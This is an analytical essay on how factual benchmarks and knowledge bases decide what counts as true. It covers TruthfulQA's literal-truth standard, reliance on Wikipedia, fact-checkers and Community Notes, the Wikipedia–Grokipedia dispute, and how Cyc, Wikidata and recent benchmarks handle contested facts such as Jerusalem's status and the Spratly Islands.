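For Lin and colleagues, a claim is true if it describes "the literal truth about the real world". They count a claim as false if it is true only according to a belief system or tradition, as with "Libras have friendly personalities". They compare their standard to those of scientific articles and Wikipedia.

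This standard settles how to interpret many questions. Someone who asks what happens if you smash a mirror may want to hear about the superstition, but "seven years of bad luck" counts as false. A response can still report a tradition if it makes clear that it is doing so. One person wrote that ugly ducklings become swans "in the fictional Hans Christian Andersen tale", and the evaluators counted this as true.

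The rule does not determine which claims are true only within a tradition. One question is whether people can turn into pillars of salt, and the evaluators marked "yes" as false. A literal reader of Genesis believes that this really happened to Lot's wife. Biology provides evidence against that belief, but the rule adds nothing to that evidence. To apply the rule to a claim that evidence does not settle, such as that God exists, evaluators would first have to decide whether the claim is true.

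Relying on evidence is an epistemic value, so the label on the Libra claim isn't value-laden. The decision to interpret questions literally by default leaves more room for non-epistemic values. A teacher of folklore might reasonably prefer a model that explains the superstition about mirrors to one that says only that the glass will break.

Some value judgments also meet the standard. Evaluators gave each response one of 13 labels, each with a score from 0 to 1, and a response needed at least 0.5 to count as truthful. The label "subjective" had a score of 0.5. Lin and colleagues illustrate this label with a response to a question about flying the US flag at night. The response said that you should display the flag properly, and it would count as truthful under this threshold.

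Two outside researchers helped check the benchmark. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false reference answer, and disagreed with the official label on 7%. The other answered 250 questions, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the responses as false. Lin and colleagues suspected that many of these discrepancies were mistakes, since both researchers had spent less than two minutes per question. They reworded 43 questions to make them less ambiguous and estimated that people who read the instructions would disagree with 2–6% of their evaluations. Very small differences between models' scores could therefore come from disagreements about the evaluations.

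This is fairly good agreement for questions that imitate everyday conversation. However, the people who agreed had read the instructions, so their agreement shows that they can apply the standard consistently, not that they would have chosen it. Two researchers are also a poor sample of the people most likely to reject the standard.

### What paraphrase can remove

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the wording mattered. They used a program to paraphrase the questions, then edited the results to preserve the original meaning. For example, "What is not legal if you are driving in Texas?" became "If you are driving in Texas, what is not legal for you to do?" GPT-3 wrongly answered both times that driving barefoot is illegal. Models' overall scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that odd phrasing had not caused most of the false answers.

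A paraphrase that preserves a question's meaning also preserves its presuppositions and its subject, such as Texas. Removing a value judgment usually requires changing what the question asks.

When a question's only problem is ambiguity, a dataset can include several specific versions of it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses 575 ambiguous questions from *AmbigQA* that expand into 2,460 specific ones. This avoids choosing a single interpretation, but if each version counts as much as a clear question, an ambiguous question gets on average over four times the weight of a clear one.

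A chatbot can instead ask what the user means. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provides 5,653 ambiguous questions with a clarifying question for each. Asking is better than guessing because it leaves the choice to the person who wants the answer. But according to *Knowing but Not Showing*, models rarely ask, even when they recognise the ambiguity. A benchmark with a fixed reference answer cannot offer this choice, because there is no user to ask.

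Dataset makers usually handle disputed labels by attributing them to a source. "Is Hezbollah a terrorist organisation?" can become "Does the US government list Hezbollah as a terrorist organisation?" Someone who objects to the label can still agree that the answer is yes. The dataset's maker still has to choose whose list to ask about, and the lists differ. The United States listed the whole of Hezbollah in 1997, while the European Union listed only its military wing in 2013.

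## Which sources decide what is true

Anyone can check whether a group is on the US government's list of terrorist organisations, because the question names its source. Most dataset questions don't name one, but whoever answered them still relied on a source. For example, OpenAI's trainers relied on web pages that named Michio Sugeno as the recipient of an award, so the reference answer reflects their trust in those pages.

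Hardwig (1985) asked in *Epistemic Dependence* whether such trust is rational. He concluded that if one person, A, has good evidence for a claim, and another, B, has none but has good reasons to think that A does, then B can rationally believe the claim. This is hard to deny, since few people could otherwise rationally believe their own date of birth. In a dataset, the trainer is usually in B's position, and so is whoever wrote the web page. Somewhere along the chain there should be someone in A's position, such as the committee that gave the award.

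The problem gets harder when two experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which one to believe. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the layperson can judge either the issue itself or the experts' reliability, and the first approach is unpromising because the experts know so much more. Goldman took the second approach. He thought laypeople could consider the experts' arguments, credentials, interests, biases, and track records, and how many other experts agree with each.

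Most of this evidence requires trusting somebody else. Credentials, for example, are only as good as the judgment of the university that awarded them. Track records are more promising because laypeople can sometimes check them. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether one happens on the day an astronomer predicted. But few people have time to check thousands of entries this way, so dataset makers usually rely on an encyclopedia, fact-checkers, a list of publishers or a crowd.

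### An encyclopedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) used Wikipedia to label the 185,445 claims in *FEVER*. Annotators wrote short claims based on sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages as of June 2017. They altered many of the claims, for example by negating them or replacing one person with another. Annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, then searched Wikipedia introductions for evidence. They labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info".

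The sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer" does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can have two nationalities. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. When the researchers checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label, though others had insufficient evidence.

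"Supported" means that Wikipedia contains evidence for the claim, not that the claim is true. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, which describes a competition based on the dataset, gives errors in information sources as a reason to develop automatic checking. But a program that checks claims against Wikipedia cannot discover Wikipedia's errors. Only 12.15% of the claims had evidence from more than one page, so if a developer treats "supported" as "true", an error on one page will often be enough to produce a false label.

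Wikipedia's editors also rely on other people, because the site's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that material comes from a reliable published source. Editors cannot add something merely because they saw it happen. Until 2012, the policy gave its standard as "verifiability, not truth". Under a separate rule on due weight, editors must cover each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Wikipedia is therefore a good guide to the views found in those sources, but a poor place to find a correct idea that has not yet appeared in them.

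Both rules depend on which sources are reliable. Editors debate this and record the results of recurring debates in a list called Perennial Sources. According to *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), the list covers only 880 web domains, and editors do not strictly enforce it. About 12.7% of English Wikipedia's citations are to domains listed as generally reliable, and 2.9% are to domains listed as generally unreliable. Most of the rest are to unlisted sources, which editors have to judge case by case.

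### Professional fact-checkers

Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Snopes investigate claims and publish verdicts, which dataset makers can reuse as labels. Thorne and colleagues describe a 2017 dataset by William Yang Wang that contains 12,800 claims from PolitiFact. Software could not easily process the fact-checkers' reasons, so programs trained on the dataset received only each claim's text and information about its speaker. A program could therefore score well partly by learning which politicians' claims PolitiFact tends to rate as false.

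Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, criticised fact-checkers for giving a single verdict on statements that contain several facts, and for rating predictions. They thought these practices assume that people cannot have a genuine political debate about facts. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly, and presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent.

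A later comparison found both consistency and a good deal of variation. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, searched 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles for claims that both had checked. They found 749 matches, and the ratings were identical for 521 of them (69.6%). They then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

- In 98 cases, the organisations used different scales. Snopes has ratings such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" that PolitiFact lacks.
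- In 59 cases, they focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact rated the claim "Mostly False" instead of "False" because lawmakers' office budgets had increased.
- In 57 cases, the claims turned out to differ in some important detail.

Timing explained most of the remaining cases. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction. According to *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news* (2023), it arose partly because PolitiFact interpreted "anyone" to mean "any American".

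This is good evidence that Snopes and PolitiFact rarely disagree about what happened. But a dataset's labels could still depend on which organisation supplied them. Even if a developer combined "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", the two organisations' ratings would differ for 193 of the 749 claims (25.8%).

The two organisations also select different claims. Only about 6% of the claims each checked had a match in the other's articles. Snopes rated 28.65% of its claims as true or mostly true, compared with 10.95% for PolitiFact, so a model trained only on PolitiFact's verdicts might learn to call too many claims false. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated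 "Half True".

Uscinski objected in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that agreement between fact-checkers could come from shared political biases. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad made the same objection in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (2024) about researchers who defer to fact-checkers or a scientific consensus. Someone has to decide which fact-checkers to trust and what counts as a consensus.

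Agreement between fact-checkers is not by itself evidence that they share a bias, though they may. People of any political view can check whether congressional salaries have changed since 2009. Uscinski also mentions claims about the causes of political and economic events, and the objection is stronger for these. If two fact-checkers agree that a tax cut caused a recession, they may have made the same contestable assumptions about what would have happened without it.

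### A list of trusted publishers

A dataset's maker can accept any publisher that meets a standard, instead of choosing one fact-checker. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper from Google, did this with a dataset called FactCheckQA. Its claims come from fact-checking articles by publishers that follow the code of principles of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations. Models are scored on whether their judgment of each claim matches the publisher's verdict. The smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 model scored little better than chance, and the largest scored about 80%.

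The name "trusted source alignment" is accurate, because the score measures agreement with the chosen publishers. It measures truthfulness only to the extent that they are right. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticizes the network's code for never defining "fact". It also reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, supplied more than 45% of the fact-checking industry's revenue as of 2024. A common funder could give fact-checkers similar incentives, though the funding doesn't show that Meta influenced any verdict.

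Rating publishers takes much less work than checking claims, but it doesn't settle disagreements between approved publishers. A list that includes both history.com and Wikipedia, for example, gives no reason to prefer either one's date for Nixon's retirement.

### Agreement between opposed raters

On Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note becomes public only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

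X has published the method. In its basic form, it predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the program infers from patterns in the ratings. X decides whether to show a note mainly on the basis of iₙ.

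Suppose 80 raters from one political camp and 20 from the other rate two notes. The first note gets helpful ratings from 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one, or 74% of all raters. The second gets them from 60% of each camp. The first note would win a simple vote. But if μ is 0.5 and all the raters are equally generous, the formula attributes the first note's popularity to viewpoint and gives it an iₙ of 0, while the second note gets 0.1.

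In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) used notes written in 2025 to build a dataset of 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages. They kept notes that raters had found helpful and removed those about images or videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then extracted claims that people could understand without seeing the post. It labelled a claim false if the post asserted it and the note refuted it, and true if the note asserted or supported it.

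In an audit of 361 claims, the labels matched the notes every time and matched annotators' own judgments of the facts 90.3% of the time. The 90.3% may be somewhat high because the annotators could see the note and the label while judging. In some of the roughly 35 mismatches, GPT-5.5 had made a claim more specific than the original or changed its strength, for example from "the highest" to "among the highest". In others, the note was about the context of a claim rather than the claim itself. Others involved contested legal or historical questions, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note's position and the annotator's were both reasonable.

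The method has an advantage over a single team of fact-checkers because it usually rejects notes that appeal to only one political side. But it also usually rejects true claims that only one side accepts, so the dataset underrepresents the claims on which political groups disagree most, much as SimpleQA leaves out questions on which its trainers disagreed. Both sides can also share a mistake, and raters may find a note helpful without checking its evidence.

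Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues also tested whether models did better when given the web addresses cited in the notes. On a scale of 0 to 100, Grok 4.3's score rose from 83.8 to 85.8 and GPT-5-nano's from 75.6 to 77.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not improve. The researchers suggest training models to look for the kinds of sources that people found helpful. But the correct answers in this test came from the same notes as the web addresses, so some of the improvement may only be because a model tends to reach the same verdict as a note's writer when it reads the same pages.

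### One account of a contested event

In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) themselves decided which accounts in the *HistoricalMisinfo* dataset were factual. They selected 500 contested events and wrote two accounts of each, one labelled factual and the other revisionist. They used scholarly and archival sources, mostly in English or from Western academic literature, and no professional historians took part.

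Some labels are easy to justify. For example, one entry contrasts the account that Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews with the claim that people have exaggerated or invented these murders. The evidence for the first account is overwhelming.

The entry on the 1979 war between China and Vietnam is harder to divide into fact and falsehood. The factual account begins with China's large-scale ground offensive into Vietnam. The revisionist account gives the official Chinese position that China had won a "self-defensive counterattack" after Vietnam provoked it at the border and intervened in Cambodia. Both sides can accept that Chinese troops crossed the border. Whether they acted in self-defence depends partly on what happened beforehand and partly on which provocations justify an invasion.

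Ortu and colleagues had three language models judge whether other models' responses were closer to the factual account. They instructed the judges to penalise understatement, but not to fail a response for giving a higher death toll than the reference as long as it reflected the severity of the event. A response that doubled a death toll could therefore pass when one that halved it would fail. People often understate death tolls to excuse atrocities, which is a moral reason to treat the two errors differently, but it doesn't make the higher figure more accurate.

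To check the judges, five people rated 30 responses. The judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86.2% of the time. This is moderately reassuring about the judging, but it doesn't show that historians would accept the 500 factual accounts. At least one entry is inconsistent. Its title dates Guinea's Cultural Revolution to 1960, but its factual account dates the start to 1968.

The choice of events also matters. Seven countries account for 84.2% of the entries, including 100 events for China and 50 for Guinea. The United States and the United Kingdom have two each. Ortu and colleagues say they prioritised historically or currently controversial regimes, and acknowledge that their own perspectives influenced which events they chose and what their summaries left out. They released all the accounts for others to challenge.

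### When two sources are one

Requiring a second source protects against errors only if the second source doesn't contain the same ones. Suppose two websites are each wrong about 5% of dates. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dates. Even then, they will often give different wrong dates, so comparing them would reveal the error. But if the second website copies every date from the first, both are wrong about the same 5% of dates and they always agree.

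Copying only some of the dates can also do a lot of damage. If the second website copies a fraction c of its dates and finds the others independently, with the same error rate, both websites are wrong in a fraction

0.05c + 0.0025(1 − c)

of cases. With c = 0.3, this is about 1.7%, nearly seven times the figure for independent websites.

Goldman made a similar point about experts. If a follower would repeat a guru's claim whether it was true or not, the repetition should not make anyone more confident in it. Coady's *When experts disagree* argues that the underlying principle, that only independent opinions add weight, is not always true. Much depends on how the follower decides what to repeat. A local historian might take dates from Wikipedia but leave out any that conflict with the town archive. If she repeats a date, that is some evidence for it, because she might have caught an error.

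SimpleQA requires sources from two web domains for each question, but this rule does not ensure that the sources are independent. Wei and colleagues report that Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, or roughly 80%. Each of these questions also had a page from another domain, but the writer of that page may have relied on Wikipedia. Nobody has published how often this happened, so it is unclear how much the second source improved SimpleQA's accuracy.

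A shared mistake can reveal copying. Wikipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India contains the ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996". Triedman and Mantzarlis found the same phrase in Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. A notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia appeared on 56% of Grokipedia's articles, but not on this one. A rule that only counts domains would treat the two articles as two sources.

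### The dispute over Wikipedia

Musk had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he promised that Grokipedia would aim for the whole truth. American politicians were criticising Wikipedia at about the same time. In August 2025, the Republican representatives James Comer and Nancy Mace began investigating organised attempts to bias its articles. In October, Senator Ted Cruz complained about Perennial Sources to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. He objected that editors rated MSNBC and CNN as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science.

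The foundation replied to such criticism by pointing to Wikipedia's public policies and its oversight by volunteers, who decide what the articles say. It added that even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist. A comparison by Triedman and Mantzarlis largely supports this last point. They collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles and used software to score how similar their meaning was to that of Wikipedia's articles, with 1 meaning practically identical. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90, and those without it 0.77.

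The two encyclopedias differ more in what they cite. Triedman and Mantzarlis first classified citations using Perennial Sources, a list written by Wikipedia's own editors. Because that list could favour Wikipedia, the researchers also used reliability scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites.

| Type of source | Share of Wikipedia's citations (%) | Share of Grokipedia's citations (%) |
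|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable, according to Wikipedia's editors | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Generally unreliable, according to Wikipedia's editors | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Blacklisted by Wikipedia's editors | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Outside reliability score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4 | 21.3 |

Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny fractions of Grokipedia's citations. It cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia overall, and its average article has more citations at every level of quality. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, though he and Mantzarlis did the study independently of it.

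*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 articles from each encyclopedia. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's, which fits the other study. But academic sources were about 2.7 times as common in Wikipedia, whereas Triedman and Mantzarlis thought Grokipedia relied on them more. Their study covered only the 100 most-cited domains, of which 19 were academic for Grokipedia and two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* classified every citation in its sample, but its Wikipedia articles averaged 337 citations each, so they must have been unusually long. Neither result shows which encyclopedia relies more on academic sources in a typical article.

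### Are source lists partisan?

In Cruz's examples, Wikipedia's editors rate Fox News, a conservative channel, lower than two of its liberal competitors. The editors may be judging conservative outlets more harshly for the same mistakes, or Fox News may make more mistakes about politics. The ratings are compatible with either explanation.

Track records could help settle this. Researchers could take random stories from each outlet, remove the outlet's name, and compare the stories with records that people on both sides accept, such as court filings and vote counts. They would still have to decide how serious an error must be to count, and whether leaving out an important fact is an error. The two studies comparing Wikipedia's citations with Grokipedia's do not answer the question, because neither checked whether the cited pages, or the articles themselves, were correct.

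The outside reliability scores are some evidence that the editors' ratings reflect more than their own prejudices, though the people who produced those scores may share the editors' politics. Community Notes is a better check because its raters have different viewpoints. The sources cited most often in the helpful English notes that Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues used include *The Guardian*, Reuters, US government websites and Wikipedia. The raters were judging notes rather than publishers, so they may have accepted a particular citation without trusting its publisher in general. But they probably wouldn't have found such notes helpful so often if one side rejected the sources altogether.

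The case for unequal ratings is therefore strong for extreme sources. A reader can doubt a neo-Nazi forum's account of the Holocaust without sharing the politics of Wikipedia's editors. The case is weaker for large news organisations, where a fair comparison would need the kind of blind check described above.

The choice of sources matters more for some datasets than others. The founding date of a Colombian town will probably be the same whether a trainer finds it through MSNBC or Fox News. A dataset of politicians' statements depends much more on its sources, because they determine which statements it includes and how it labels the half-true ones.

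## How knowledge bases record disputed facts

When two good sources disagree, someone compiling facts can record both answers if the structure of the database allows it. Many factual datasets start from a knowledge base, a structured store of statements about things and their properties, so its structure also limits the questions that developers can generate from it.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star described this kind of limit in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about classification. An early international list of causes of death had about 200 categories because a census form had room for about that many, so the statistics could not show other causes. In South Africa under apartheid, officials had to assign everyone to a race, and sometimes put members of one family into different races. Bowker and Star argued that any set of categories makes some points of view easy to record and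 others hard.

### Subject, property and value

The simplest knowledge bases consist of triples, which are statements with a subject, a property and a value, such as (Turbo, founding date, 1840). A program can answer "When was Turbo founded?" by looking up the triple with that subject and property.

A triple contains only a subject, a relation and an object. (Barack Obama, position held, president of the United States) leaves out the dates, so a reader cannot tell that he left office in 2017. (chocolate, made from, sugar) does not show whether sugar is a main ingredient. Claude 3 Haiku generated this objection to the statement in Allen and Groth's test.

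A designer can also limit a property to one value. This helps catch errors in dates of birth, because if an editor enters two dates for the same person, at least one must be wrong. But the correct date may be unknown. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery, did not know his date of birth, and sources give both 1817 and 1818. With only one value allowed, an editor has to pick a year or leave the entry blank. If she picks 1818, users will see a date that looks as certain as any other.

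### Separate contexts in Cyc

Recording two conflicting values for a fact causes trouble for programs that draw inferences from the database, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a database contains both "Crimea is in Russia" and "Crimea is not in Russia". From the first statement, a program can infer "Crimea is in Russia or Turbo was founded in 1066", even though the two claims are unrelated. The second statement rules out the Crimea claim, so the program can conclude that Turbo was founded in 1066.

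Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense, avoids this by dividing its knowledge into contexts, known as microtheories. Each statement holds in a context and not in general. Logicians write this as

ist(c, p),

which means that p is true in context c. One context can contain the statement that there are no vampires, while another, for fiction, contains the statement that Dracula is a vampire. No context may contradict itself, but two contexts may contradict each other. Contexts can also share what they have in common by inheriting statements from a more general one.

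An engineer could record Crimea as part of Russia in a context for Russian law and as part of Ukraine in a context for Ukrainian law. A program reasoning about either legal system would not run into the contradiction. But people who ask where Crimea is rarely name a legal system, so someone still has to choose a default context. Deciding which contexts to create also involves judgment. Giving each country's law its own context treats the two claims as the same kind of thing, which many Ukrainians would reject.

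### Sourced claims in Wikidata

The charity behind Wikipedia launched Wikidata in 2012. Wikidata's founders did not expect everyone to agree about what was true, so they let volunteers enter conflicting values for the same property. Each statement contains a triple, to which editors can add three things:

- References give the sources of the value.
- Qualifiers add details, such as a start date, a method of measurement, or who disputes the statement.
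- A rank marks the value as preferred, normal or deprecated. Normal is the default.

With qualifiers, the statement about Obama becomes (Barack Obama, position held, president of the United States)[start: 2009, end: 2017].

According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, a property that should ideally have one value can have others that give historical information, an alternative perspective, or the result of a different method. When editors disagree, community consensus determines the value, and editors give it the preferred rank. They can still add other points of view as extra values with sources and qualifiers. The deprecated rank is mostly for mistakes and for claims that no longer stand. Wikidata's listed reasons for using it include "incorrect value", "election result invalidated" and, for a date of death, "person found to be alive".

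Read strictly, a Wikidata statement means that a source gives a certain value. This resembles Cyc's approach, with a source in place of a context. However, a user can easily separate the value from its source and qualifiers. The short form of a query returns only the "best" value, according to Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value*. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements* defines the best statements as the non-deprecated ones with the highest rank. If four values all have normal rank, the query returns all four. If an editor then marks one as preferred, it returns only that one.

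A well-sourced minority view therefore disappears from simple queries just as a mistake does. The editor may not have intended this. A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* pointed out that Wikidata exports statements as "truthy", its term for the simple triples, based on rank alone, and that editors do not consciously choose this status. The same Phabricator page includes the idea of keeping only the top-ranked statements if Wikidata suffered a catastrophic loss of data. Most queries would still work, but the minority views would be lost.

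Editors do not always use these tools as the designers intended. One complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users do not notice ranks, and that some delete values they should have marked as deprecated. *Controversies in Wikidata* (Diego, 2022) found that editors use the qualifier "statement disputed by" mainly on a few properties, and that popular items have more controversy. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that people agree, especially on subjects that few editors have looked at.

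### The capital of Israel

Israel passed a law in 1980 that made Jerusalem its capital, and the UN Security Council declared the law null and void. The Palestinian Basic Law names Jerusalem as the capital of Palestine. In Wikidata's format, an editor could record this as

(Israel, capital, Jerusalem)[statement disputed by: UN Security Council]

(State of Palestine, capital, Jerusalem).

A database can list Jerusalem as the capital of both Israel and Palestine without breaking a rule that each country has only one capital, because the two statements have different subjects. They conflict only if Jerusalem is the subject and the property "capital of" allows just one value. An editor then has to choose between Israel and Palestine, though the designer may have set that limit with cities like Paris in mind.

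Suppose a developer generates questions by putting country names into the template "What is the capital of …?" A simple query for Israel returns "Jerusalem" without the qualifier, and this becomes the reference answer. A model that answers "Jerusalem" gets full marks, and explaining the dispute earns no extra credit. If the developer's list of countries omits Palestine, the test will not include the Palestinian claim.

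Search engines simplify disputed facts in much the same way. In work published in 2016, Heather Ford and Mark Graham traced information about Jerusalem from Wikipedia to structured databases and Google. Wikipedia's article discussed the city's status at length, but Google's fact panel listed Jerusalem as the capital of Israel without showing readers the source or the disagreement.

GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers extracted from a language model, has several triples about the dispute over Jerusalem. One gives the city's status as "disputed", but a triple like this cannot show which claims people dispute or who disputes them. Another gives East Jerusalem as the capital of the State of Palestine. GPTKB links "East Jerusalem" to its entry for Jerusalem as a whole, so a program that follows the link loses the distinction between the city and its eastern part, which is central to the dispute.

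### From a knowledge base to a test

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses a test of 1,400 questions to estimate the size of language models from how many obscure facts they know. Li checked the harder Wikidata questions against Wikipedia and other sources, and sorted the faulty ones into five classes.

| Problem | Example | Li's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata is wrong | It credits a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it | Correct the answer |
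| Li's software picked the wrong date | It dated a museum to 1905, when its building went up, instead of 1947 | Correct the answer |
| The question is ambiguous | "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to several places | Add the state or country |
| The answer is politically or legally contested | Wikidata places Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam | Drop the question or accept Wikidata's answer |
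| Several answers are right | A cinema in Tangier had three founders | Accept any of them |

Li corrected four answers, reworded 64 questions and replaced 51. Before the audit, all the Wikidata questions in the two hardest of the test's seven tiers asked for founding years. Li expanded them to cover 16 kinds of fact, including the country in which a cape or island lies. The test became more varied, but questions about countries can raise sovereignty disputes that don't usually arise with founding years.

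The contested cases include Cape Plaka in Crimea, which Wikidata places in Ukraine. Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014, but most governments regard it as Ukrainian. Li dropped a question about Loaita Cay, which China, Vietnam and the Philippines all claim. Li writes that Wikidata gives one answer in such cases, but Wikidata allows several values, so either its editors had entered only one or Li's queries had kept only one.

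Li's method of sorting questions by difficulty can also remove disputed questions. Six models of increasing ability answered each question, and Li dropped any question that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. This removed about 15% of questions. Li takes this pattern as a sign that there are legitimate reasons to contest the answer, though the weaker model may sometimes just have guessed correctly.

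A question went into the hardest tier if all six models failed it. If every model placed Loaita Cay in the Philippines and was marked wrong, the test would treat the cay's location as a very obscure fact, although the models may contain a good deal of information about it. Errors in Li's own answers had a similar effect. When Li corrected them, the affected questions all moved from the seventh tier to the fifth, because some models marked wrong had been right.

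Contested questions probably have little effect on Li's estimates of model size. In a separate check, removing 89 questions, mostly because of ambiguous names, changed the estimates for leading models by less than 5%. Contested questions matter more to someone who reads the individual answers as a list of facts.

Some dataset makers deliberately remove real conflicts. *ConflictBank* (2024), which tests how models handle conflicting information, uses about 2.9 million claims from Wikidata. It keeps only one value for each subject and property, which removes any real contradictions, then adds artificial conflicts based on misinformation, facts that change over time, and words with several meanings. This lets researchers control exactly what a model sees, but none of these types covers a case like Loaita Cay, where governments give different answers about the same place at the same time.

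### Whether models acknowledge disputes

In *DYNAMICQA*, an early test of disputed facts, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia's editing history. They searched articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial for cases where one editor had changed a word and the next had changed it back. They excluded edits by anonymous users to avoid vandalism, and turned the remaining cases into 694 questions, each with two possible answers. Three small models answered these and other questions several times, and their answers varied more on facts that were disputed or had changed over time than on stable ones.

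That does not mean the models acknowledged the disputes, because a model that gives different answers at different times may still give each user a single confident answer. It is also unclear how many of the 694 questions concern real disputes, since an editor may undo a change simply because it is wrong. The people who checked the questions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

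In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026), Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata and checked whether four models mentioned that the claims were disputed. None did so reliably, and letting the models reason before answering made their performance worse overall. Fane and Surdeanu argue that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose authority one recognises.

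Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a benchmark called ElephantBench to test whether models recall both answers when sources disagree. They started with web pages that a quality filter had rejected, because such pages contain facts that rarely appear in models' training data. Software found pairs of pages that gave different values for the same thing, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote questions about them, and another model searched for independent evidence for each value. After human review, 1,094 questions remained.

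The researchers told the models to give every value they could recall if reputable sources disagreed. The best of the 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to 45.3%. Models might well mention disagreement less often in ordinary use, without that instruction. The 1,094 questions come from only about 400 underlying disagreements, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 1,094 independent questions.

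Here, reasoning led some models to give both answers more often. The share of questions that received both answers rose by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell slightly for the two smallest Qwen 3.5 models. Without reasoning, one of these Qwen models gave both 4 and 5 August 1962 as reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death. With reasoning, it gave only 5 August and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". The overall result differs from Fane and Surdeanu's, perhaps because recalling two values when told to list them is a different task from volunteering that a claim is disputed.

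Models gave both answers more often when more web pages supported the less common one. Pan and colleagues treat this as a sign of more complete memory. Whether that is desirable depends on why the sources disagree, and many of the answers in ElephantBench are mistakes. One question is how many New Zealand MPs voted for a same-sex marriage bill at its first reading. Early reports gave 78, but the corrected total was 80. A model that answers only "80" gets the same partial credit as one that answers only "78". To get full credit by explaining that 78 was an early figure, a model must have memorized the mistake as well as the correct total.

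Some questions also hint that there are two answers, although their writers were instructed not to do this. One question in the published data for *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks for Mother Teresa's birth date in one set of sources "versus" another. The first set gives 26 August 1910, when she was born, and the second gives 27 August, when she was baptised. A biographer can accept both dates once she knows what each refers to, so they are not really in dispute.

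A model that has both answers may still fail to report the conflict. *WikiContradict* (2024) gave models two Wikipedia passages that contradicted each other. All five models in its human evaluation had difficulty writing an answer that reflected the conflict, especially when noticing it required some reasoning. Current models are much stronger, but Wikipedia still contains many contradictions they could miss. Stanford researchers built WikiCollide (2025), a dataset of these contradictions, and estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. They also found such contradictions behind 4% of the examples in *AmbigQA*.

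### Errors, disputes and denials

Two sources may give different values because one contains a mistake, because recognised authorities disagree, or because someone denies what the evidence shows. These cases can look the same in a knowledge base, so a dataset's maker has to tell them apart.

Mistakes are often the easiest conflicting claims to identify, because people usually withdraw them. A journalist who reported 78 votes had no reason to insist on that number after the correction. Governments that claim the same island do not withdraw their claims, because each already knows the other's arguments. But Holocaust deniers also persist, so persistence alone does not make a dispute legitimate.

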